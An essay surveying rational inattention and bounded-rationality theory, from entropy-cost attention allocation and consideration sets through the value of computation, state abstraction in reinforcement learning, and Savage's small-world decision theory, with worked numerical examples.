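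The best signal in this case is the true dryness plus bell-curve noise. It reduces her uncertainty about the soil from σ² to some smaller variance v, and she waters according to her best estimate. Her expected loss is then ra²v. The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the signal costs (λ/2) log(σ²/v). She therefore chooses v to minimise

ra²v + (λ/2) log(σ²/v)

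Setting the derivative to zero gives v = λ/(2ra²). She can't end up more uncertain than she started, so if this number is larger than σ² she buys no information and v stays at σ². Her attention is the share of the variance that she removes, 1 − v/σ², which gives

attention = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²))

Attention of 1 would mean she knows exactly how dry the soil is, and attention of 0 means she gives the usual amount of water whatever the weather. Attention rises with the stakes (r), the crop's sensitivity (a) and her initial uncertainty (σ²), and falls as information becomes harder to get (λ).

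Suppose the farmer now has three fields, one each of rice, wheat and olives. She waters them separately, and their dryness varies independently. Let λ, r and σ² all be 1, and let a be 2 for rice, 1 for wheat and 0.5 for olives.

| Field | a | Expected loss if she learns nothing | Attention | Expected loss after learning | Information bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.5 bits |
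| Wheat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits |
| Olives | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 bits |

She acquires information about a field until the expected loss there falls to λ/2, which is 0.5. The expected loss on the olives starts below that level, so she ignores them. Dividing the same 2 bits evenly between the fields would have raised her total expected loss substantially, from 1.25 to 2.08. The premise that the capacity argument needed is therefore true in this example.

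Costly information also widens the differences in how strongly the farmer responds to each field. A fully informed farmer would respond twice as strongly to dryness in the rice as in the wheat. When information is costly, the farmer responds 3.5 times as strongly, because the rice is more sensitive to dryness and the farmer also watches it more closely.

The best allocation changes with the circumstances. If the olive field's variance rose from 1 to 4, the farmer's best level of attention to it would be 0.5. She could provide this without neglecting the rice, because she can buy as much information as she likes at the price λ. Sims's 2003 model instead sets a hard limit on total information. With a limit of 2 bits, she would start with the same allocation, but if the rice field's variance rose to 4, she would use all 2 bits on the rice and none on the wheat. The formula still holds, but λ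 is now the value to her of a little more capacity instead of a given price, and in this example it rises from 1 to 2. The hard limit is closer to the bottleneck that psychologists looked for, since giving more attention to one thing leaves less for others.

### When the best agent does not rank states

If all three crops had a = 1, each field would get attention of 0.5. Unequal stakes can also lead to equal attention. In the original example, the rice and the wheat would both get 0.5 if information about the rice cost four times as much as information about the wheat.

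Under other assumptions, however, an agent may pay unequal attention to things with equal stakes. If the farmer could learn about a field only by walking to it, and had time to visit only two of three identical fields, she would have to ignore one. Learning can also raise the stakes. In work by Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, an investor who learns more about an asset buys more of it, which makes it worth learning still more about. For some objectives, the investor ends up studying only one asset.

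The result also changes if the farmer has only one decision to make. Suppose one valve waters all three fields, and its best setting depends on their total need, 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the dryness of the rice, the wheat and the olives. The best signal is then a single noisy reading of the total. Her attention to it is about 0.90, so she responds to dryness in each field 90 per cent as strongly as a fully informed farmer would, even in the olives, which she ignored before. She does not rank the fields, and may not even know which one is dry. (In Xavier Gabaix's related model of "sparsity", by contrast, agents respond more or less strongly to variables that the modeller has picked in advance.) But she needs a gauge that shows the total. If she has to inspect the fields separately, the formula applies to each field again and she ignores the olives.

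When several decisions affect one another, the agent may attend to combinations of features that we would not ordinarily list as features themselves. In *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020), a consumer decides how much of two goods to buy. Her taste for each varies, and she can think about only one thing: her taste for one of the goods, the difference between her tastes, or their sum. If the goods are substitutes, like a restaurant dinner and a play, she thinks about the difference. A number θ between −1 and 1 measures how easily one good replaces the other, and the ratio of the value of knowing the difference to the value of knowing the sum is 1/(1 − θ) to 1/(1 + θ). At θ = 0.5, knowing the difference is three times as valuable as knowing the sum. Since she never thinks about the sum, her total spending stays fixed, as if she had set herself an entertainment budget. If the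 goods are complements, θ is negative, and she thinks only about how much to buy in total and always buys the goods in the same proportions.

With more goods, the consumer has an order of importance for such combinations and may ignore the least important ones. This is an attention structure, but the order depends on how her decisions interact, so one could not work it out just from a list of the things in the world that vary.

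Even when the farmer ranks her three fields, she is not ranking states of the world in the strict sense. She attends more to the rice than to the olives, but within the rice field she estimates moisture equally precisely whether the soil is soaked or parched, because her expected loss depends only on the remaining variance and not on how dry the soil is.

Other kinds of loss do make some levels of a variable more important to know precisely than others. If a bank charges high fees on overdrafts, a customer has more reason to know the exact balance when it is negative than when it is comfortably positive. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that the customer might read the figure closely only if it starts with a minus sign or is printed in red.

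Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, found the same pattern in a savings problem. A person divides their wealth between spending now and spending later, without knowing exactly how much they have. Sims compared a very risk-averse person, for whom spending close to nothing in either period would be disastrous, with a less risk-averse one. He gave them almost the same amount of information, 0.85 and 0.88 bits. The more risk-averse person used this information to match spending closely to wealth when wealth was low, but as a result often spent too little when wealth was high.

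### Options the agent never considers

The olives got no attention because even a little information about them would have cost more than it saved. An agent may likewise rule out some options without looking into them.

Maćkowiak and colleagues use the example of an employer who decides whether to hire an applicant. Hiring is worth the applicant's quality, and rejecting the applicant is worth a known amount R. In a simple version, quality is either half a unit above R (a good applicant) or half a unit below it (a bad one). Let λ be 0.25. If good and bad applicants are equally common, the employer hires 88 per cent of the good ones and 12 per cent of the bad ones. Now suppose that the employer can see which group an applicant belongs to, and believes that the groups differ:

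| Share of the group that is good | Good applicants hired | Bad applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 96% | 30% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 30% | 70% | 4% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The employer reads applications only from groups in which between 12 and 88 per cent of applicants are good. Without reading their applications, it hires everyone from groups above that range and rejects everyone from groups below it, including the good applicants. If the employer is wrong about a group whose applications it doesn't read, it can't learn this from them. This is one reason mistaken beliefs can do more harm to an agent that chooses what to learn than to one that receives its information regardless.

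Marketing researchers call the options that a buyer seriously considers a consideration set. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, prove when an option belongs to it. The choice rule alone doesn't settle this, because an agent that always takes the same action satisfies the rule whichever action it is. They show that a strategy is optimal only if every option i that the agent never takes also meets the condition

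Σₓ g(x) exp(U(i, x)/λ) / [Σⱼ P(j) exp(U(j, x)/λ)] ≤ 1

In each state, the fraction compares option i with the mixture of options that the agent already uses. The exponentials give heavy weight to states where the option would be far better than that mixture, so the agent may use a risky option that its average payoff alone would not justify. Engh (2026) extends this result and the choice rule to choice sets of any kind.

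In one of their examples, exactly one of ten products is good. It is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The first product has a 22 per cent chance of being good, and each later product has a chance 20 per cent smaller than the one before. When λ = 1, the buyer considers only the first three products and chooses them 54, 32 and 14 per cent of the time. There is a 45 per cent chance that the good product is among the seven the buyer never considers. The buyer learns just enough about the three it considers that whichever one it picks has the same chance of being good, about 31 per cent.

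Another of their examples shows that the consideration set need not shrink steadily as information becomes more costly. A safe option is worth 5.5 for certain, and five risky options are each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. When information is very costly (λ = 30), the agent considers only the safe option. At λ = 20 it considers all six. At λ = 2 it considers only the risky ones, because it can usually find one worth 10, and identifying the one case in 32 in which all five are worth 0 would cost too much. At λ = 1 identifying that case is worth the cost, so the agent considers the safe option again.

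Agents may also ignore most of the options in a continuous range. In one version of Sims's savings problem, wealth could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the best strategy was to spend exactly 0.4 in 72 per cent of cases. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that limited capacity leads agents to repeat certain distinct actions where a fully informed agent would adjust smoothly.

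### Whether agents can choose any signal at any time

The model assumes that the agent can get information in any form it likes. This is fairly realistic for someone with a search engine or an expert to question, but much less so for a prospector who can find out if there is oil under a field only by drilling. Sims made a similar point in 2006 with the example of a chief executive who could run a clinical trial, test two packages on a focus group, or step outside to see if it is raining. If the two possible answers to each question are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields one bit, but their costs don't depend on the number of bits. Sims intended the theory for information that is already freely available but that people fail to use.

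Even when information is free, an agent may be unable to learn the useful part directly. Suppose an umbrella is in one cupboard and a sun hat is in the other, and someone needs to open the cupboard that suits the weather. If the weather and the arrangement are independent and each fifty-fifty, knowing whether to open the left or right cupboard takes only 1 bit of information. But a person who has to find out the weather and the arrangement separately needs 2 bits. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) analyses problems of this kind and adds a term to the information cost for the learning that mutual information with the action does not count.

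### Whether mutual information is the right cost

Matějka and McKay justify the entropy cost with yes-or-no questions. If an agent pays a fixed amount per question and asks the best possible ones, its expected cost is proportional to mutual information. It follows that only the payoffs in the states matter, not how alike the states are. For example, finding out whether an urn of 100 balls holds 49 or 51 red ones costs the same as finding out whether it holds 10 or 90, since one question settles either. This is right if a person can ask someone who knows, but clearly not if they have to look at the balls.

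Economists have proposed other cost functions for this reason. Hébert and Woodford's makes nearby states harder to tell apart than distant ones, which fits perceptual experiments better. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) generalises the mutual-information cost to allow for people whose accuracy responds less to rewards than that cost implies.

The exact logit form and the bell-curve signals require the entropy cost. The finding that more important and more uncertain variables get more attention does not, and Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to hold for most reasonable cost functions. The finding that some variables get no attention is less robust. If a first glance at each field took almost no effort and only close study took a lot, the farmer would glance at the olives too.

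### How a limited agent could find the best strategy

The most obvious objection is that these agents are too clever. An agent that can't process all the information available to it still works out the best way to process part of it, which looks like a harder problem than processing all of it.

Caplin and colleagues describe a simple procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess about how often to take each action overall. The choice rule then gives how often to take each action in each state, and averaging over the states gives a better guess. Repeating these steps always leads to the best strategy. But every round uses the payoff of every action in every state, so an agent that ran the algorithm in its head would have to consider all of these payoffs to decide what to ignore.

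Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the model is "as-if". It describes behaviour that people have worked out once and then reuse, learned through experience, or inherited from evolution. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at without solving any equations. *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025) gives much the same defence. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that this defence has limits. Drivers know where to look for road signs, but if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, they are unlikely to pick out just the information they need.

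This defence is reasonable, and it avoids the regress of deciding how to decide because the agent learns beforehand. But it weakens the case for adjustable weighting, because it works best when the same situation recurs, and a fixed weighting could do just as well there. It supports adjustable weighting only if the situation varies in ways that the agent has met before and can recognise with little effort, as with the red ink on the bank statement.

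The defence is also weaker for options that get no attention. The personnel manager can learn from experience which lines of a CV predict good work, because she sees how the people she hires turn out. But if she rejects everyone in a group without reading their CVs, she never sees how they would have done, so she can't learn whether she was right to reject them, however often she repeats the decision.

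### Which reading of "need" the proofs support

These results are about the best limited agent. A limited agent can avoid having an attention structure, since the farmer can divide her 2 bits evenly, though she will lose more of her crop. The results also don't show that every agent needs an attention structure regardless of its capacity. When λ = 0, attention is 1 for every field with anything at stake, and the agent always takes the best action.

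The best limited agent needs an attention structure if it can learn about things separately and they differ in stakes, uncertainty or how hard they are to learn about, unless these differences cancel out. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so most limited agents probably meet this condition. But the need may be slight. If the farmer's three crops had sensitivities of 1.1, 1 and 0.9, dividing 2 bits evenly between them would raise her expected loss only about 1 per cent above the minimum.

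## Limits on computation: planning, deliberation and merged states

The farmer who ignored her olives lacked information. A chess player can see the whole board, and the worth of every move follows from the rules, but she doesn't have time to work it out. Rational inattention leaves out this limit, because its models penalize the agent for taking in information but not for thinking. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the limit by treating each step of thought as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

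### The value of a computation

The value of computation, which is the expected gain from a further step of thought minus the expected loss from taking it, depends on how urgent the decision is. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first presented in 1987) describes a system in an intensive-care unit that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition with a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the system computes, but the patient is gasping for breath while it does so. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a discount that falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the system should stop at the peak, even though more computing would improve the estimate.

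Urgency also affects which method is best. If the patient is fairly stable, random sampling works best, as it improves slowly but keeps improving. If the patient's oxygen suddenly drops, it is better to start with the most important relationships between symptoms and diseases and add the rest if time allows. With almost no time, a stored rule may be better than either. This is adjustable weighting, because the system gives parts of the problem different amounts of processing depending on the situation.

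Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more general rule in 1991, which Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain in detail. At any moment the agent has a default action α, the one that looks best so far. The net value of a computation S is

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

where α_S is the action the agent would choose after the computation, |S| is how long the computation takes, and TC is the cost of that delay. The agent keeps carrying out the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive one, and then it acts.

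Suppose the chess player has three moves. Trading queens is worth 10. A sacrifice is worth either 11.5 or 7.5, and a pawn move is worth either 4 or 0, with equal odds in each case. A minute's thought about either uncertain move would show her what it is worth. By default she trades queens, because the sacrifice is worth only 9.5 on average. If she thinks about the sacrifice, half the time she will find that it is worth 11.5 and gain 1.5 by switching to it, and half the time she will trade queens anyway, so she gains 0.75 on average. She gains nothing by thinking about the pawn move, because even at its best it is much worse than trading queens. If a minute is worth 0.3 to her, she should think about the sacrifice and ignore the pawn move. If a minute is worth 1, she should trade queens at once.

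She is equally uncertain about the sacrifice and the pawn move, and would learn 1 bit by thinking about either. They differ only in whether the answer could change her move, which also depends on her other options. Thinking about the sacrifice would gain her 1 if trading queens were worth 9.5, but nothing if trading queens were worth 12.

### The cost of choosing what to think about

Working out these values also takes thought. The player had to consider the pawn move long enough to see that it wasn't worth considering further. Horvitz notes that a system has to limit the effort it spends on choosing computations, or it faces a regress like the one Watzl described for attention.

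Russell and Wefald use shortcuts to reduce this effort. Their agent looks only one step of thought ahead and values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards. It can also estimate a step's benefit from statistics about similar past steps.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too early. Suppose the sacrifice is worth 6, plus 2.5 if it leads to a successful attack on the king and another 2.5 if it leads to a successful attack on the queen. Each attack has an even chance of working, so the sacrifice is worth 8.5 on average. If the player checks one attack and finds that it works, the average rises to 9.75, which is still less than the 10 she gets from trading queens. No single check can change her move, so under the rule she stops thinking. But one time in four both attacks work and the sacrifice is worth 11. If she checks one attack, and checks the other only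 if the first works, she gains 0.25 on average from an average of 1.5 checks. This is worthwhile if each check subtracts 0.05 from her total, but an agent that looks only one step ahead won't make the first check.

A limit on attention makes planning easier in one respect. In *Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) study agents that have a fixed amount of attention and want to learn particular things. One agent wants to know whether two theorems are true. It doesn't have enough attention to prove both at once, but it has enough to prove the first and then look up the fact that the first implies the second. Belardinelli and Rendsvig show that no program can determine in every case whether a successful plan exists. But if every question uses some attention, a program can always determine this, though it may be slow, because the agents eventually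 run out of attention and their knowledge stops changing.

### When even effort is best

Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean, whose work Schut and Wooldridge also review, asked how an agent should divide its thinking time between several problems. They assumed that the agent can stop thinking about a problem at any time and use its best answer so far, and that each extra minute on a problem helps less than the one before. The best schedule then gives each slice of time to the problem where it adds the most value, among those whose deadlines haven't passed.

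Under these assumptions, dividing effort evenly is best when the problems are interchangeable. Suppose someone has ten minutes to write two equally important letters, and the value of each letter is the square root of the minutes she spends on it. Five minutes on each gives a total of 4.47, while ten minutes on one gives only 3.16. If one letter matters twice as much as the other, she does best to spend eight minutes on it and two on the other, for a total of 7.07, compared with 6.71 if she divides the time evenly.

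An agent need not divide its effort evenly between interchangeable problems if the returns to effort don't diminish. For example, someone with ten minutes to spend on two proofs that each take ten minutes should work on only one, because half a proof is worth nothing.

Spreading effort evenly may also be wasteful when the agent only has to choose one of several interchangeable options. Suppose each of two closed boxes has a 50% chance of containing a prize, and a player can keep one box. She should open one, keep it if it contains a prize, and otherwise take the other. Opening the second box before choosing would not change her choice, so she has a reason to open only one, though no reason to prefer either.

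### How plans filter options

The chess player started with a list of three moves, but most decisions don't come with a list. In 1988 Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack argued that the plans an agent already has help it to produce one. Suppose a woman plans to take the nine o'clock train to a conference. Their account works roughly as follows:

1. Her plan is partial. It includes the train but not how she will get to the station, which gives her a definite problem to think about.
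2. She thinks of ways to solve it, such as a bus or a taxi. Other options come from what happens around her, such as a friend's invitation to breakfast at nine.
3. A filter checks each option against her existing plans and removes those that conflict with them. Breakfast drops out without her asking how much she would enjoy it.
4. An override mechanism lets some conflicting options through if they show signs of being important, such as a call from her child's school.
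5. She weighs up only the options that are left. Her decision becomes part of her plan, and so part of the filter for later options.

The filter saves effort only if checking an option for conflict is easier than weighing it up. It will sometimes remove an option that was better than the plan. Suppose 20 conflicting options come up in a day, weighing up each one takes effort worth 1 unit, and one of them is worth 10 units more than her plan. If she weighs up all of them, she loses 10 overall. If she ignores them all, she breaks even. If her override lets through four for her to weigh up, including the good one, she gains 6. But if three of the 20 were that good, she would gain 10 by weighing up everything, so a strict filter is more suitable when few conflicting options are better than the plan.

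Such a filter is an attention structure over options, and it is adjustable because a new plan makes different options worth considering. The filter checks only for conflicts with the plan, but the woman considered what she wanted when she made that plan, so value can guide attention indirectly.

### A simulated animal with selective attention

An agent that concentrates on one plan may miss a danger or an opportunity elsewhere. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* tests whether such an agent can still do well in a world full of both. It uses Tyrrell's 1993 simulation, in which a small male animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs and poisonous food, groom, sleep in its den and find mates. The animal is blind at night and usually misperceives anything not right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates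 in its lifetime.

Tyrrell had compared five ways of controlling the animal and recommended one that was fully informed. All its parts run constantly, each rating its own relevance to the animal's needs and surroundings. The system commits to nothing before it picks the final action, so it can find compromises that serve several needs at once. Bryson's system, Edmund, instead has a ranked list of drives. On each cycle, it picks the highest-ranked triggered drive and attends only to that drive's current plan until it has completed one basic action. Then it starts again from the top of the list.

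Edmund outperformed Tyrrell's fully informed system. This is good evidence that an animal can ignore much of what is going on and still do well in a dangerous, fast-changing world, but weaker evidence that selective attention saves the animal effort. Tyrrell's system had more information, and would have done at least as well as Edmund if it had used that information perfectly. Bryson attributes the result to selective systems being simpler, and so easier for evolution or human designers to develop. If so, selectivity mainly saved effort for the designer. Edmund's individual behaviours also keep monitoring the parts of the world that matter to them, so the system is more selective about what guides its next action than about what it senses.

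### Merging states

An agent can also save effort by treating different states of the world as the same. A map that merges states in this way is called a state abstraction. To see which states an agent can safely merge, let Q(s, a) be the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It discounts later rewards, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use a condition under which an agent may merge states s₁ and s₂ if

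maxₐ |Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

In other words, every action must have nearly the same value in both states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman proved in 2016 that merging such states reduces the agent's expected discounted return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², whatever state it starts in.

Raman and colleagues give an example with four states, which we can picture as rooms in a ring. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in room 1 or room 3, and nothing in rooms 2 and 4. On each step it can stay or move to either neighbouring room, and γ is 0.9. Suppose it can find out only one thing about where it is. If it learns whether the room's number is even, it merges room 1 with room 3 and room 2 with room 4. It loses nothing, because it can still stay in the odd rooms and leave the even ones, and it earns 9.5 on average over the four starting rooms. If it learns only whether the number is divisible by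 3, it merges rooms 1, 2 and 4. It then can't stay in room 1 and leave rooms 2 and 4, because it can't tell them apart. The best it can do is keep moving in one direction until it reaches room 3, which earns it about 9.1 on average.

The better map merges rooms on opposite sides of the ring and separates neighbours, because it groups rooms by how valuable each action is in them. Such a map is a percept that encodes value, like the thermometer dial that shows only "safe" and "unsafe", and it has the same drawback. If the rewards moved to rooms 1 and 2, knowing whether the room's number was even would help little.

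The theorem's limit on the loss can be very loose. In the worse map, staying is worth 10 in room 1 but 8.1 in room 2, so ε is 1.9 and the limit is 380. Yet no agent can earn more than 10 in these rooms, and the real loss never exceeds 0.9. The limit is informative only when ε is tiny or the agent cares little about the future. A designer can use it to check that a careful merge is safe, but a large value is not evidence that a merge does harm.

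Raman and colleagues use the condition to choose "concepts", which are yes-or-no facts about the state that people can understand, such as whether a paddle is above a certain height. Their method picks a limited number of concepts to avoid merging states in which actions have different values. They compared it with three simpler methods on five tasks, using a quarter of the available concepts. When the agent could read the concepts without error, their method did best on four tasks, by margins from 5 per cent in a boxing video game to 159 per cent in balancing a pole. It did poorly on the video game Pong. The method needs estimates of Q from an agent that has already learned the task, so it shows which distinctions such an agent can drop, but not how an agent that is still learning could find them.

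### Learning which states to merge

A beginner could start with a coarse map and refine it. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to do so. He proves that the error in the agent's estimates of value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real one. Once the learning error is as small as the abstraction error, further practice on the simplified problem helps little, and the agent should move to a finer map. Rosas builds the maps using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing data with limited loss.

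Rosas tested the rule on three small grid worlds. The agents performed optimally with only 13 to 32 per cent of the original state-action combinations, as measured by the information they kept. The agent that moved between four rooms kept 37 per cent of the states and 86 per cent of the actions. The agent that drove a taxi kept 67 per cent of the states but only 24 per cent of the actions, since picking up and dropping off passengers are useful only in a few situations.

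A learner also needs some way to judge which map is better. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare two candidates, information and value. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent scores each action by the reward and information it expects to gain. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can fail badly when the rewards don't change over time. After an agent has tried an action n times, its error in estimating the action's value is roughly proportional to 1/√n, but the information it expects from another try is roughly proportional to 1/n. After 100 tries, the error is about a tenth of what it was after the first, and the expected information about a hundredth. The agent's incentive to explore therefore fades while its estimates may still be wrong, and it can give up on the best action for good.

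Taking the square root of the information solves this problem, but Kandemir and Çelikok prove a weaker guarantee for the corrected agent than the one for a method that tracks uncertainty about value directly. The corrected agent does better than that method when an opponent keeps setting new goals in response to what the agent has seen. General knowledge of how the world works helps with any goal, but estimates made for one goal can mislead the agent about another.

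Value is the better guide for choosing which states to merge. An agent that is curious about its observations may prefer a worse action because it leads to more varied ones. If the agent instead judges each way of merging states by how well it can predict the merged states, it may never discover that it has merged too many. In the extreme case, an agent that merged everything into one state would always predict the next state correctly. Predicting value avoids this problem because every way of merging has to predict the same thing. These results cover worst cases in small formal worlds, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

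### Agents that see the world only partly

Until now, the agent could always tell which state it was in, unless a map hid it. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, study agents that receive only noisy observations. They say that an agent has selective attention if its internal state carries less information about the world than its observations do. Their minimum-information principle is that, among agents that keep their average losses below a given level, the best is the one whose actions depend least on its observations. Such an agent minimises

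C + I(o; a)/β

where C is its average loss, I(o; a) is the mutual information between observation and action, and 1/β is the price of information. The best policy follows Matějka and McKay's choice rule, with observations in place of states and expected losses in place of utilities. These losses include later ones, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. This makes the problem much harder, and Fox and Tishby know of no efficient method that is sure to find the best policy.

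One of their examples is a robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Each action fails 20 per cent of the time. The robot's location sensor is right 88 per cent of the time, but the sensor that shows whether it is carrying something is right only 70 per cent of the time. When the penalty for using information is high, the robot acts almost at random. As the penalty falls, it relies more on both sensors and its behaviour becomes more regular. Eventually it is so regular that a clock is a better guide than the load sensor to whether the robot is carrying something. The robot then uses the clock to decide when to move and the location sensor to decide where. When the penalty is lower still, it follows a four-step schedule and unloads on time even if its sensors show that it is in the wrong place or has nothing to unload.

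When information became easier to get, the farmer always gave each field at least as much attention as before. The robot can instead give its load sensor less attention, because its habits have made another source more useful. So what the best agent attends to depends on its behavior as well as on what is at stake.

In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) assume that agents see the state perfectly but apply a similar penalty for making actions depend on it. The penalty in each state depends on how far the agent's behaviour there departs from its overall habits. If the agent moves in all four directions equally often overall, the penalty is 2 bits in a square where it always goes left and zero in a square where it moves at random. In simulations of a frozen lake with holes and of a path beside a cliff, larger penalties led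 to simpler behaviour and lower rewards.

Even with large penalties, the agents still behaved distinctively near the holes, the cliff and the goal, where mistakes matter most. They therefore rank states in the strict sense, unlike the farmer, who measured wet and dry soil equally precisely. However, the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not how dangerous the state is. It is small on a dangerous square if the agent's usual move is safe there. Wu and Sims assume that reaction time rises with this penalty, so their agents should hesitate near the cliff. Wu and Sims have not yet compared these predictions with human reaction times.

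When Wu and Sims moved agents through a series of 20 maps, those with larger penalties lost less reward just after each switch, but they ended up getting less reward on each map.

### Whether merged states are an attention structure

An agent with fewer internal states than the world has states must merge some world states. Unless it merges them all, it gives features unequal weight, but it may still treat states equally. The agent that knows only whether its room number is even treats all four rooms alike, since each shares a label with one other. It gives full weight to whether the number is even and none to which side of the ring the room is on. The agent that knows only whether the number is divisible by 3 treats the states unequally, because room 3 is the only room that doesn't share its label.

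A map that never changes can still produce adjustable weighting if its states include the agent's situation. A taxi driver on the way to pick up a passenger can often ignore the destination until the passenger gets in. A single fixed map could merge destinations while the taxi is empty and separate them while it is occupied, so the driver would process the destination only when carrying a passenger. Rosas's rule produces a slower kind of adjustment, because the map changes as the agent learns and not as its situation changes.

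Merging states doesn't necessarily save any perception. An agent that reads the number on a door and keeps only whether it is even saves memory and later thought, but it still has to perceive the whole number. It would save perception as well if it could detect the merged state directly, for example because a lamp was lit in every even-numbered room. The agent acts identically in both cases and loses the same amount by merging, so its choices alone can't show whether it perceives selectively or only thinks selectively.

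## Decision theory with an incomplete description of the world

The agents that merged states to save effort started with a complete list of states, which people hardly ever have. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation of expected utility theory, gave the example of a man called Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Each of these three outcomes is itself a gamble, although it looks certain. Jones will enjoy the convertible much more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

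Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. The "grand world" leaves out nothing that matters. Each state of a small world stands for a set of grand-world states, and each outcome stands for a gamble in the grand world. A person in the grand world would make only one decision, which is how to live.

*Making decisions in large worlds* distinguishes small worlds from large ones with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross before you come to them. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds, though many of his followers apply it everywhere.

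### When a coarse state has the right value

An expected utility maximiser can leave out detail without changing how it ranks its options. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that it can treat many fine outcomes as one coarse outcome, as long as the coarse outcome's value is the average of the fine outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

The difficulty is that the weights on the finer states can change. Suppose a woman can go to a concert or stay at home. Her description of the evening includes the state "at the concert", which covers two finer states: a seat where she can hear well, worth 10 to her, and a seat behind a pillar, worth 0. If she leaves work early, the two are equally likely, so she values the concert at 5. She goes, because an evening at home is worth a certain 4. One day she can't leave until late and has only a 20 per cent chance of a good seat,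 so the concert is worth 2. If she still values it at 5, she will go and be worse off by 2 on average than if she had stayed at home.

A single value for the concert is right for every act only if no act changes the odds within the coarse state. News can also change those odds, for example if she hears that the hall is nearly full. She can avoid the mistake without a seating plan, as long as she knows whether her chance of a good seat is above 40 per cent.

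Savage's theory assumes that acts don't affect how likely the states are, so it can't handle the woman's problem unless she describes the states differently. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that Savage's agent doesn't assign probabilities to its own acts. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* notes that a theory the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 also covers states that depend on acts. Jeffrey's theory values a description by averaging over the ways the description could come true, so "at the concert after leaving late" gets 2. But the woman still has to notice that leaving late makes a difference.

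Savage also found that a small world can make an agent's beliefs look different from what they are. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and a convertible is worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one. He would rather have a ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is sunny (worth 1.5) than one that wins it if the summer is wet (worth 0.5). An observer who assumes that a convertible always has the same value will conclude that Jones thinks a sunny summer is three times as likely as a wet one. Jones's choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms within the small world, so they won't reveal the error. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with working out that, in general, choices determine a person's probabilities only if the value of each outcome doesn't depend on the state. Any attempt to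 separate perception from valuation by watching what agents choose therefore depends on this condition.

Coarse descriptions cause more trouble for agents who don't maximise expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better. In Thoma and Weisberg's example, a gamble pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent squares the probability of reaching each higher level. The gamble is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 to this agent. If the agent first merges the two worse outcomes and values them by the same method, they are worth 1/4, and the whole gamble is worth only 4/9, even though the odds inside the merged outcome haven't changed.

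Buchak meant the theory to explain why many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But a person who takes the certain million can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. When Thoma and Weisberg added modest uncertainty about the rest of life to every outcome, the same cautious agent preferred the gamble, valuing it at 0.900 and the million at 0.887. They take this as an objection to the theory. It also means that if people do weigh risks as the theory describes, their choices depend on how finely they describe their options.

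### How much detail to include

In Savage's ideal, a person has already taken every consideration into account, at least implicitly, so spelling one out can't change the decision. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this and treats every small world (a simplified description of the decision) as provisional. The agent starts with a simple description and enlarges it as it deliberates, and its best act may change as a result. One objection is that such an agent could commit to one bet when, after more thought, it would have favoured another, and the two bets together guarantee a loss. The reply is that nobody would take the second bet after committing to the first. This seems right, but it leaves open when the agent should stop adding detail.

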